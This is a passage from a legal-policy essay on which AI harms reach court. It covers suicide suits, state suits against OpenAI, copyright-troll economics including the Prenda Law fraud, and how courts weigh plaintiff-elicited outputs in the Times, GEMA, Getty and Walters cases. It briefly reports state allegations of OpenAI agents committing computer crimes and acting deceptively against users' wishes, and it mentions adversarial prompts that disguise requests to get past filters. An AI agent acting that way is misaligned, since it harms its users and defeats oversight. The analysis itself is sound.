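Edelson PC advertises that it filed the first suit in "every major category of AI harm", which it lists as wrongful death, homicide, stalking, mass-casualty planning and copyright. Curl and Rozenshtein give six quite different categories in a list written for lawmakers. They leave out copyright because they are interested in harm from using AI, not from building it. The table compares the suits with their list.

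| Category | Harm that has reached court | Harm that mostly has not |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False statements about named people; sexual deepfakes | Deception of voters; everyday factual errors |
| Biased automated decisions | Job applicants' claims against hiring software, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | Bias against people who never learn that software rated them |
| Privacy and surveillance | Face databases; recorded calls; children's data | Leaks and monitoring that nobody notices |
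| Economic harm from automation | Almost nothing | Lost jobs; greater inequality |
| Security threats | Violence by people who had used a chatbot | Most AI-assisted fraud and hacking; attacks that failed |
| Psychological harm | Suicide, psychosis and severe dependence | Milder harm spread over many users |

Five of the six categories have at least one lawsuit. This doesn't show that lawsuits cover AI harms well, because one suit is enough to count a category as covered, and the categories don't measure how common or serious each harm is. Curl and Rozenshtein call their list neither comprehensive nor free of overlaps. An incident database would give counts, but the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, depends heavily on news reports. Lawsuits generate news, so comparing them with this database would overstate the share of harms that reach court.

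Even for suicide, which dominates the injury suits, the total number of cases in which a chatbot made matters worse is unknown. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations that showed clear signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The existing suits might cover most of the cases if ChatGPT made matters worse in one such conversation in 100,000, but they cover almost none if it did so in one in a hundred.

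The lawsuits seem to follow risk to some extent. By November 2025, Character.AI and Google faced five product-liability suits and OpenAI faced eight, but Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. Character.AI therefore attracted over 20 times as many suits per user, as one would expect if an app built around emotional attachment and popular with teenagers is more dangerous than a general assistant. OpenAI's share of the suits also looks less like unfair targeting given its market share, since the plaintiffs' petition cites a report that 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT.

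The choices of a few lawyers could produce much of the same pattern. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center together filed Garcia's suit, took on five more families with claims against Character.AI, and filed the seven suits of November 2025 against OpenAI. If they had started with a different app, the early figures might have looked very different. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports that numerous firms are now setting up practices for AI suicide cases and advertising for clients. That should turn up more suicides linked to chatbots, but not necessarily other kinds of harm.

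Chatbot injuries reach court in large part because the conversations are saved. Charbel Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in just three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). A grieving parent with a password can find in an afternoon what would take months to get from most companies' files. In terms of the payoff rule, searching takes almost no effort and the possible award is very large. A transcript gives a lawyer enough to file a complaint, though it doesn't settle what caused a death.

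A job applicant rejected by software, unlike a chatbot user, has no transcript to use as evidence. The applicant usually does not see the score, does not know how others scored, and may not know that software was involved. Proving bias takes data on many applicants, which only the employer or the software company holds. The lack of a transcript probably explains better than the size of the harm why suits over hiring software are rarer than suits over chatbots.

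Diffuse harm fails to produce private lawsuits for a different reason. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT's users have "lost critical thinking skills", and cites an international study in which AI assistants made errors in around 45% of their answers about the news. Even if both claims are true, hardly any individual user could prove a loss larger than the filing fee.

Near misses don't reach court because they leave no injured person who could sue. According to the Tumbler Ridge complaints, OpenAI knew of the danger eight months before the shooting. If the shooter had given up the plan, OpenAI's decision not to call the police would have been no better or worse, but no court would have examined it.

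Misuse of AI by third parties is more likely to reach court when it ends in a killing. Police investigate murders and recover suspects' messages, so victims' families can learn that a chatbot was involved without having to investigate themselves. Police rarely investigate fraud and hacking as thoroughly, so victims of those crimes seldom receive a transcript of the chatbot conversation.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be hard to sue successfully even after a murder. The developer has no user account to flag and no record of the conversation, and it may argue that the user or someone else removed the safeguards. These developers do face suits over training, which they control. Authors sued Meta, for example, over the books used to train its Llama models. Plaintiffs can learn through discovery what went into an open-weight model, but seldom how people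 later used it.

Most of these obstacles apply to catastrophic risk. There is no victim until the catastrophe happens, and the damage may then be more than the developer can pay. Character.AI has shown that a company can run out of money long before damage reaches that scale.

### Misbehaving agents in the state suits

The October state suits are the best available test of this account because they raise one of the missing harms. They discuss "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's wishes, and Iowa's suit has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. None of the four individual injury suits filed that week centres on such an agent.

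The states could do this because they do not need an injured client. Florida's complaint rests on the attorney general's power to enforce the law in the public interest. States can also demand documents before they sue, which private plaintiffs normally cannot do. In June 2026, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

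But the states did not discover the problem with agents themselves; their complaints cite OpenAI's recent admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The wider charge that OpenAI rushes its safety testing draws on whistleblowers and other internal critics. If OpenAI had not made those admissions, the complaints would probably contain much less about agents. The suits may put legal pressure on OpenAI over a known fault, but so far they have done little to uncover others.

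The legal theory also limits which harms the states can sue over. They mainly claim that OpenAI deceived the public, so an agent's misbehaviour matters chiefly as evidence that the company's safety promises were false. A developer that had promised less would be harder to sue, even if its agents were equally dangerous. Iowa's separate count could matter more if it survives, because it targets the testing itself.

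The nine states also can't be relied on to cover the harms that private suits miss. Attorneys general choose their cases too, and they consider voters and budgets as well as harm. Only eight sued in October, seven of them Republicans, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Claims about children's safety had just won billions from Meta, and they take up far more of the new complaints than claims about the agents do.

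## What mass copyright suits show about settlements and planted evidence

Few of the suits described so far reached a verdict, so courts have seldom tested the plaintiffs' evidence. Mass copyright suits against people who share films online show how much money a plaintiff can make from untested evidence. In one group of these suits, two lawyers planted the evidence.

### From an internet address to a settlement offer

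Most of these suits concern BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files. A user with a film splits it into small pieces and posts a file that helps other users' computers find them. Each computer that receives a piece passes it on, as the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) of the two lawyers explains. The computers must have one another's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, so anyone who joins can record the addresses.

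A copyright owner who wants to sue logs these IP addresses. An address reveals the internet provider but not the customer, so the owner sues "John Doe" and asks the judge for early discovery, which is permission to subpoena the provider for the customer's name before the other side has joined the case. Usually nobody opposes the request, because the customer does not know about the suit yet. Once the provider gives the name, the owner's lawyer writes to the customer and offers to settle.

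The letter usually threatens statutory damages, which in copyright cases run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A jury once awarded $1.92 million over 24 songs that would have cost about $54 to buy, though an appeals court later set the sum at $222,000. Settlements usually cost $2,000 to $4,000, according to Sag's *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* (2015).

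### Why an innocent person may pay

Suppose the letter asks for $5,000, and a lawyer would charge $30,000 to defend the case to the end. An innocent customer who fights and wins spends six times what settling would have cost, unless the court makes the copyright owner pay the customer's legal fees. Even a customer certain to win would need a better than 83% chance of recovering the full $30,000 for fighting to cost less, on average, than settling.

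Innocent and guilty customers receive the same settlement offer. The guilty have more reason to accept it, but both are likely to pay, so a settlement provides almost no evidence of who downloaded the film. Wright (2013), in *Order Issuing Sanctions*, described one such offer as "calculated to be just below the cost of a bare-bones defense". Most of the films are pornographic, so many customers will also pay to keep their names out of public court records.

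Someone who refused to settle and fought the suit might spend much less than $30,000, because the lawyers in Wright's case tended to drop a suit when they met a determined defendant. But a customer who has just opened the letter cannot know that.

Sag sets out the plaintiff's side of the calculation as a formula:

Profit = N × (P × Y − Cv) − Cf

Suppose a plaintiff sues people for sharing copyrighted work, and 30% of them settle for an average of $3,000 each. Identifying and pursuing each person costs $200. Detecting the sharing, drafting the complaint and asking for subpoenas costs $10,000 in total, however many people are sued. On average, a suit against one person loses $9,300, a suit against 100 people makes $60,000, and a suit against 1,000 makes $690,000.

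The formula does not include the chance of winning at trial. Sag assumes only that the case looks strong enough to make some people want to settle.

Statutory damages can also push a company with plenty of lawyers to settle. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, damages on the pirated books could in principle have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion, and the company settled for four times the minimum. The strength of the claim mattered more than in a typical John Doe case, because the judge had already ruled against Anthropic on those books.

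### How common these suits are

Critics call plaintiffs who sue in this way "copyright trolls", meaning they care more about making money from lawsuits than about selling or licensing their work. To find out how much of the courts' work such plaintiffs create, Sag collected all 41,769 copyright cases filed in the federal trial courts from January 2001 to March 2014 and picked out by hand those with "Doe" or a similar placeholder in the title.

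These John Doe suits made up 19% of copyright cases over the period, but 43% of the 3,817 filed in 2013. They were the majority that year in 19 of the 92 districts he covered, and 76% of them concerned pornography. Courthouse News' *Porno pirates are thrust of copyright debate* (2025) cites a study that attributed 58% of federal copyright cases in 2015 to such plaintiffs.

Sag and Jake Haskell followed this in 2018 with *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, a guide for defendants and judges. According to *Copyright Trolling*, a page on Sag's website, the guide covers weaknesses in the plaintiffs' IP address evidence, subpoena requests, damages claims and practice of suing many people together. Sag and Haskell describe the usual strategy as filing a flood of complaints, getting the defendants' names, settling as many claims as possible and abandoning the rest.

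Sag's figures may exaggerate the problem, as Balganesh and Gelbach (2016) argue in *Debunking the Myth of the Copyright Troll Apocalypse*. They found that one company, Malibu Media, accounted for much of the growth in filings. It sued only a few people at a time and, in their view, hardly counted as a troll. They also accuse Sag of switching between the number of suits and the number of defendants. Most suits named few people, but a handful named thousands, which distorted any count of defendants.

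Balganesh and Gelbach also object to Sag's definition of a troll as someone who systematically claims rights they lack, brings poorly supported claims or seeks disproportionate remedies. A weak claim may be obvious only after a court has rejected it. The definition would also seem to cover the record industry, which had sent demand letters to more than 35,000 people by 2008. Sag exempts the record companies because they wanted to deter file sharing, not to earn income from suing. Balganesh and Gelbach reply that American law does not generally forbid making a business of litigation.

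The unit of counting matters. Voltage Pictures' litigation over one film, *The Hurt Locker*, eventually named 24,500 defendants but would add little to a count of suits. If judges made a plaintiff like Voltage sue each person separately, John Doe suits would dominate the docket even though no more people had been accused. The share of cases therefore measures the burden on courts better than it measures the number of people who receive letters. But the dispute over who counts as a troll does not affect the $5,000 example, in which an innocent person has reason to pay regardless of the plaintiff's motives.

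### Strike 3 and its suit against Meta

The largest plaintiff today is Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films. It filed 4,088 copyright suits in 2025, up from 3,932 in 2024, and has filed more than 20,000 since 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*. It accounts for more than half of recent American copyright suits. By the end of the year, 68% of its 2025 suits had closed, typically after a confidential settlement.

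Courthouse News reports that some lawyers estimate the suits bring in $15 million to $20 million a year, though Strike 3 has never confirmed this. At around 4,000 suits a year, that would be roughly $3,700 to $5,000 per suit. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Strike 3 sues too many innocent people. Justin Hughes, another law professor, replies that nobody has enough evidence for a trial when they send a demand letter, because getting that evidence is the purpose of discovery. So few cases reach trial that nobody outside the company can calculate its error rate.

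In July 2025, Strike 3 and an affiliated company used the same methods against Meta, an AI developer. Meta employees had testified in a suit by book authors that the company used six groups of cloud servers to download pirated material. Strike 3 then searched its archive of recorded downloads and found that 47 IP addresses belonging to Meta had downloaded its films 157 times since 2018. It looked for other addresses with similar activity and raised the total to 6,008 downloads of 2,396 films. At $150,000 per film, Meta could owe $359 million.

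Meta says that employees, contractors or visitors may have downloaded the films for themselves. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let the suit proceed on June 11. In one day, the addresses had downloaded pornography, a superhero cartoon and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, all with "teen" in the file name. They had also downloaded eight episodes of *Ted Lasso* out of order. Lee thought these downloads looked more like software searching for keywords than people choosing something to watch. Strike 3 did not have to show that Meta trained a model on the films, because copying them was itself an infringement.

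The ruling establishes only that the accusation is plausible. Strike 3 looked for days on which file names matched, so its list of matches cannot show how many would occur by chance. Lee left objections to the method for later. Only 157 of the 6,008 downloads came from Meta's known addresses. If Strike 3 could not use the matches to link Meta to the rest, the maximum damages would fall to about $24 million.

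Unlike most of Strike 3's targets, Meta can afford to make a court examine this evidence. The suit also shows how a plaintiff can use testimony from another case to work out where to look for evidence.

### The Prenda Law fraud

John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, lawyers in Illinois and Minnesota, began suing unnamed defendants in September 2010 on behalf of companies that owned pornographic films. At first they recorded cases of people sharing the films, obtained their names and demanded about $3,000 from each.

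In April 2011, an associate working for Steele and his partner uploaded one client's film to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, without the client's consent. Within four weeks, the two had recorded 71 IP addresses downloading it. They sued all 71 downloaders as John Does and told the court that the downloads were unauthorised. Once the court let them subpoena the internet providers, they dropped the suit and pursued the customers privately. By December 2012 they had filed about 200 such suits over two films, seeking the people behind more than 3,000 addresses. Steele admitted all this in the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement and Sentencing Stipulations* (2017).

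The lawyers also became their own clients. They set up shell companies to hold the copyrights, and a new firm, Prenda Law, that nominally belonged to another lawyer. Their paralegal, Mark Lutz, posed as the companies' manager. The name of Steele's groundskeeper, Alan Cooper, appeared on a copyright transfer. From May 2012 they filmed pornography themselves in Chicago, Miami and Las Vegas. They made no real effort to sell these films. Instead, they had the associate upload them and then threatened the people who downloaded them.

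That October, after judges had begun to limit subpoenas in copyright suits, Steele and Hansmeier switched to inventing crimes. They claimed that hackers had broken into the computers of Guava, another of their shell companies, which owned no computers. The "hackers" were people they had caught downloading films. Some agreed to be sued if they didn't have to pay, which let the lawyers subpoena the names of the defendants' supposed accomplices.

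### How the fraud came out

A few defendants fought back. At a hearing in Florida in November 2012, Lutz posed as a film company's representative and lied about knowing the lawyer who nominally owned Prenda. According to *Exhibits to the Declaration of Morgan E. Pietz* (2013), the judge invited the defence to seek sanctions for an attempted fraud on the court. Pietz, who represented a John Doe in California, had been pressing Prenda's local lawyer to prove that the Alan Cooper in the firm's documents was not the groundskeeper.

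Otis Wright, the judge in Pietz's case, had already cancelled the early subpoenas when he invited Pietz to present evidence in February 2013 (*Order to Show Cause re Sanctions*, 2013). He later summoned Steele, Hansmeier and Paul Duffy, Prenda's nominal owner, but all three refused to testify. On May 6, Wright found that the three secretly controlled the companies and had stolen Cooper's identity. He ordered them, their companies and their local lawyer to pay $81,319.72. Pietz's fees alone came to $36,150, about nine times the $4,000 a typical defendant would have paid to settle.

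Evidence of planted films, which Wright's order had not addressed, came out a month later in another Florida case, when defence expert Delvan Neville traced uploads by a Pirate Bay user called "sharkmp4". Techdirt's *New Filing Presents Evidence That John Steele Uploaded Videos To BitTorrent Himself* (2013) reported that one film had appeared on the site three days before a Prenda shell company applied for the copyright. Techdirt's *Irony Alert* (2013) reported that The Pirate Bay's records pointed to the same IP address Neville had found. In August, a defence subpoena to Comcast tied the address to Steele and Hansmeier.

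Neville's report came 26 months after the first planted film. Prosecutors did not charge Hansmeier and Steele until December 2016. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and money laundering. In 2019, more than eight years after that first upload, a judge sentenced Hansmeier to 14 years in prison and Steele to five.

Their firms had collected more than $6 million in settlements, and Hansmeier admitted that more than $3 million of it was fraudulent. The court ordered repayment of only $1.54 million because an FBI agent had counted just the payments he could link to specific victims (Kelly, 2021, *United States of America v. Paul R. Hansmeier*). Hansmeier argued on appeal that concealing his role was not fraud if people really had infringed the copyrights. The appeals court disagreed because judges would have been much more sceptical of the subpoena requests if they had known who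 planted the films and who would get the money.

### Observed, invited and fabricated violations

Prenda used three kinds of evidence, which require different checks.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the plaintiff's record can show | What a court still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed violation | Downloads of a film that a stranger uploaded | Someone used that connection to share the film | Who it was, and whether the log is accurate |
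| Invited violation | Downloads of a film that the plaintiff's lawyers uploaded | Someone accepted the offer | Who supplied the film, and whether that amounted to permission |
| Fabricated violation | The hacking of Guava's computers | Nothing, because it never happened | Whether the computers existed |

Even an observed violation can lead to the wrong person, since a household or office may share one internet connection. Wright noted that Prenda's records did not show that anyone had downloaded enough of a film to watch it. Most disability testers also rely on observed violations. They may visit a website only to sue, but the accessibility barrier already existed when they arrived.

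Invited violations are harder to interpret. The downloads of Prenda's films were real, and many of the downloaders may have intended to break the law. But the downloads do not show how much infringement would have happened without the lawyers. Nor do they show that anybody lost a sale, because some of the films were never for sale. Copyright suits over AI outputs raise a similar question when the plaintiff wrote the prompt that produced the copy.

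A defendant who is offered a settlement may be unable to tell whether the evidence was planted. Someone who downloaded a planted film received much the same letter as someone who had downloaded a stranger's copy. Prenda asked for less than a rebuttal would cost and dropped cases it might have to prove, so it avoided the cost of proof that Landes and Posner had expected to discourage false accusations.

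### Which court responses worked

Judges disagreed about whether people who shared the same film could be sued together. Splitting them into separate suits reduces the economies of scale in Sag's formula. In the example above, a suit against 100 people makes $60,000, while a suit against one person loses $9,300.

This limit did not end the business, however. Strike 3 files thousands of suits that each target a single address. Reusing the same complaint makes the fixed cost of each new suit much lower. In the example, suing one person becomes profitable once that cost falls below $700. AI drafting could lower it further. The limit may also have encouraged Prenda's worst conduct, since inventing a hacking conspiracy gave it a new reason to subpoena many names through one defendant.

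Closer scrutiny of subpoenas probably did more to stop Prenda than the $81,319.72 penalty, because Prenda needed subpoenas to get the names of people to threaten. Wright cancelled its subpoenas, asked who owned the companies, and alerted other judges, state bars, prosecutors and the tax authorities. Courts elsewhere refused subpoenas and dismissed suits. Kelly writes that the courts' responses "effectively ended" the operation. The penalty was under 2% of the $6 million Prenda collected. Wright thought deterring the lawyers would take a seven-figure sum, but he considered his findings insufficient to support one and expected the lawyers to hide their money.

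A judge cannot refuse a subpoena just because the plaintiff sues often. In 2018 Judge Royce Lamberth denied Strike 3's subpoena request and called its litigation a "high-tech shakedown", but an appeals court reversed him in 2020. Prenda's suits were different because its lawyers had lied about who owned the copyrights and where the films came from.

Courts can also require better evidence against the person named. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that paying for an internet connection does not by itself make someone a plausible infringer. The plaintiff also needs evidence such as other downloads from the same internet address that match the defendant's job or hobbies. In one case that Lee cites, a court found long use of an address insufficient against a 75-year-old with basic computer skills who lived in an apartment complex.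 This rule helps people who contest a suit more than those who pay as soon as the letter arrives, because by then the provider has already disclosed their names.

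## How courts weigh outputs that plaintiffs elicited

Strike 3 and most disability testers record violations that would have happened without them. By contrast, a lawyer who wants to show that an AI model produces harmful outputs usually has to type a prompt and save the result. This is ordinary red teaming, and much less suspicious than Prenda's planting of films, but it leaves courts with a similar problem. The model did produce the output, but only because somebody wanted evidence, so a court has to decide what it shows about the outputs that ordinary users get.

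### What one output can prove

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful output with probability r each time someone tries to get it, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that N attempts produce the output at least once is

1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is one in 10,000, then 30,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In the table, a script makes the attempts for an assumed one cent each.

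| How often the output appears | Attempts for a 95% chance of finding it | Cost of those attempts | Occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $3 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $30,000 | 1,000 |

A judge who sees only the output that the plaintiff's lawyer saved cannot tell whether ordinary use would produce it a thousand times or ten million times. One elicited output therefore proves that the model can produce it, but does not prove that it often does.

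A rare output can still matter if it does serious harm. A thousand conversations that helped teenagers plan suicide would be a disaster even among a billion uses, though the same number of wrong film dates would do little harm.

The last column also holds only if ordinary users write the same kinds of prompts as the lawyer, and they may not. If a prompt works half the time but only one use in ten million resembles it, the output appears about 50 times in a billion uses. The harm to the public depends on how often a prompt works and how often people write prompts like it. A plaintiff can measure how often a prompt works by typing it repeatedly, but the best evidence of what people actually type is usually in the developer's records.

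### OpenAI's hacking charge against the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that their chatbots reproduced its articles word for word. Exhibit J to its complaint gave 100 examples from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The Times got these by entering the opening words or sentences of its articles.

OpenAI replied that the New York Times had paid someone to hack its products, and that the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It said the Times had exploited a bug by using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

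If OpenAI was right about the effort and the 100 examples took 30,000 attempts, one attempt in 300 succeeded. That rate is too high to dismiss as a freak result if ordinary users write similar prompts. Some might, although OpenAI argued that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way. A reader who hits the newspaper's paywall often has the opening sentences of an article and a reason to want the rest.

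Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, which means helping others infringe. For that claim, the Times had to allege that ChatGPT's users were copying its articles, not just that the newspaper's own testers could. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that hundreds of pages of examples from the Times, and dozens from the Daily News, helped persuade him. He weighed them alongside allegations that copying by users was already "widely publicized".

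Stein was deciding a motion to dismiss, so his ruling did not settle whether the prompts were deceptive or how many of them failed. But it shows that elicited outputs can get a plaintiff to discovery, which may provide better evidence of what users do.

Very few outputs can be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim by a group of authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. Two were enough because he was comparing particular outputs with particular books, but they would be poor evidence that ChatGPT habitually copies novels.

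### Simple and provoked prompts in Germany

GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs when users asked for them. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI was responsible for these outputs and had infringed copyright.

CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court accepted GEMA's prompts as evidence of what the models contained, since entering prompts can show whether a work is in a language model. The court stressed that even very simple prompts produced the lyrics. This reasoning is sound as long as the prompt does not supply the words. If someone types only a song's title and gets several verses back, the verses must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. How often the prompt works hardly matters, because a model is very unlikely to produce a whole song by chance.

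GEMA also wanted OpenAI held liable for the outputs themselves. The court agreed, because OpenAI controlled the process that produced them. It accepted that an operator could lose this control to a user who "provoked" an output, but ruled that simple prompts did not do that, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Courts will have difficulty telling simple prompts from provoking ones in close cases. Someone who asks for the words of a song is using a chatbot normally, while someone who disguises the request to get past a filter is probably provoking the output. The Times's prompts fall in between, since they contained part of the article but apparently no trick.

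The distinction still gives plaintiffs a good incentive to start with the plainest prompt that works, because a lawyer who tests with elaborate prompts risks losing the claim over outputs. Ordinary users are also most likely to type plain prompts, so these tests reveal more about ordinary use.

OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, so it may not stand. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the Swiss law firm MME (2026) expects that the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

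### Getty's watermarks and the prompts of real users

Probably the most thorough examination of elicited outputs so far took place in London in June 2025, at the trial of Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its main copyright claims, one of them partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. Getty kept a trade mark claim because the generator sometimes put an imitation of the Getty Images or iStock watermark on its pictures.

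According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), both sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce the watermark from being trained on watermarked photographs.

For each version of the model and each brand, Getty had to prove only that one watermarked image had been generated in the United Kingdom, and Stability did not argue that one was too few to matter. But both sides accepted that Getty's own tests would help its case only if its prompts resembled those of real users, so the dispute was about what real users type.

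The two sides had to disclose their experiments to each other well before the trial. They exchanged written notices in December 2024 and replies in January, and the court then gave permission to use the results. Getty also agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its trade marks, such as "Getty Images", which would be weak evidence even if they produced a Getty watermark.

Emma Varty, a solicitor for Getty, and its expert, Hany Farid, used four kinds of prompt.

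| Kind of prompt | Example | What the judge made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Caption copied from Getty's website | 63 words on Barack Obama reviewing troops | No evidence that users of Stable Diffusion do this |
| Caption reworded by ChatGPT | A paraphrase of such a caption | Even less likely, since it adds a step |
| Invented prompt in the style of a caption | "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur celebrates after defeating Arsenal", with a date and place | No evidence that users copy Getty's house style |
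| Short prompt with "news photo" or "vector art" | "Vector art spaceship" | Realistic |

The figures in the judgment add up to 95 watermarked images from five older versions of the model. Only 17 came from the short prompts that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted as realistic. On the two newest versions, SD XL and v1.6, Getty made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks and got none. It did find four watermarked images in separate tests for its copyright claim, but those prompts used Getty's captions or paraphrases of them, and one included Getty's name.

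Varty accepted in cross-examination that she was interested only in getting watermarks. If a prompt produced absurd or ugly pictures, she would have kept using it as long as the watermark appeared. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, called this an "adversarial attack", but did not mean it as a criticism. He thought the experiments were valid as "a proof of existence". Both experts agreed that the experiments could not show how often users would see a watermark.

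Getty had some evidence that people paste captions into image generators. It had searched 470,000 prompts typed into its own AI generator and found 690 that shared five or more words with one of its captions, or about 15 in 10,000. Stability answered with 10,000 prompts its users had typed on three days in spring 2025, chosen by a method Getty had agreed to. Only one of them matched a caption by the same test, and it was a phrase anyone might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert".

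Andrea Gagliano, the Getty manager who had presented the company's figures, accepted under questioning that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently. Farid had offered an example of a copied caption from users of Midjourney, a rival generator, but conceded that the caption was not copied. Two of Getty's arguments failed under this kind of questioning, which few red-team reports face.

The evidence for the short prompts was not strong either. In August 2022, a Reddit user posted four pictures of a factory, made with a prompt that began "vector art", and at least one had a clear iStock watermark. Somebody else typed "news photo" to get a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, but used a version of the model outside the case. Smith thought it reasonable to infer that some British users had typed these phrases too, and that at least one had got a watermark.

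That inference doesn't need much evidence when a model is heavily used. By Getty's figures, users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website for the model, had made 170 million images by October 2022. If only one in ten million had a watermark, that would still be about 17 images. A plaintiff who needs just one example from that many uses has nearly enough evidence with a realistic prompt that sometimes works.

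Smith did not extend this reasoning to the two newest versions. Stability's internal messages showed that its engineers saw the watermarks as an obstacle to releasing SD XL and removed watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about either version after its release.

### What Stability's clean test could not rule out

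In its own test, Stability randomly chose 1,000 prompts from a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, then generated four images from each prompt on each of four versions of the model. None of the images had a watermark.

Finding no watermarks in 1,000 prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share p of prompts produce a watermark, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 prompts is (1 − p)^1,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. By the usual 95% standard, the test is therefore consistent with any rate up to about three prompts in 1,000. An article in evidence estimated that users of Stability's official channels made two million images a day. At four images per prompt, a rate of 0.3% would mean that 1,500 prompts a day produced a watermark.

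The test also missed a known fault. Stability accepted at trial that two of the four versions, v1.4 and v2.1, had put watermarks on real users' pictures. One user of v2.1 had simply asked for a "photo of two girls hugging". Another reported that about half the images from a prompt for a Japanese temple garden had something like Getty's stamp on them. A fault can be common for a few prompts and almost absent for the rest, so a sample of 1,000 can easily miss those few.

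Each side's prompts favoured its own case. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably made watermarks seem more common than they were, because the model had trained on Getty's pictures and captions. They thought Stability's probably made watermarks seem less common, because the public collection might be skewed towards artists. Smith declined to draw any conclusion about frequency from either side's experiments.

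Stability had much better evidence in the 243 million images that users had made on DreamStudio. Its lawyers said that copying them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be extremely expensive, and Getty agreed not to ask for them. Smith pointed out that Getty could have analysed the images, or a sample of them, and could not now complain about the result. If a random sample of 10,000 images had contained no watermarks, the likely rate would have been below 0.03%. If it had contained a few, Getty would have won the argument over how real users behave. American courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over samples of its users' conversations, which could provide the same kind of evidence about a chatbot.

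Getty therefore got past this stage only for the older versions. Smith then found that only a few of the watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks.

### A false output that its reader did not believe

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, nobody doubted that a real user had received the output. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was writing about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. Several attempts failed, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). ChatGPT then produced a summary that said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

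Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. The most relevant here is that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be inaccurate, and the output contained contradictions and other signs of error. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Riehl testified he did not believe the output. Cason also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover.

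Defamation law protects people's reputations, and a false statement does not harm a reputation if nobody believes it. This makes defamation hard to prove by testing a chatbot. People who ask a chatbot about themselves know when the answer is false, so they have to find somebody else who read the falsehood and took it seriously. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar installer that is suing Google, says it can do this because customers cancelled contracts.

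ChatGPT's story about Walters had only one known reader, Riehl. If ChatGPT had told the same story to a thousand other people, some of them might have believed it, but Walters and Riehl would have needed OpenAI's records to learn of those conversations, because typing more prompts would not have revealed them.

The ruling also favours developers that warn users about errors. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes Cason's test of what "a reasonable reader" in the journalist's position could have concluded. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes helps a developer meet that test, but it doesn't make the mistakes less frequent. However, the decision comes from a state trial court and depended heavily on the journalist being sceptical and having just seen ChatGPT fail. Someone who sees a false accusation at the top of a page of search results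 hasn't been warned in that way.

### Decoy child accounts in New Mexico

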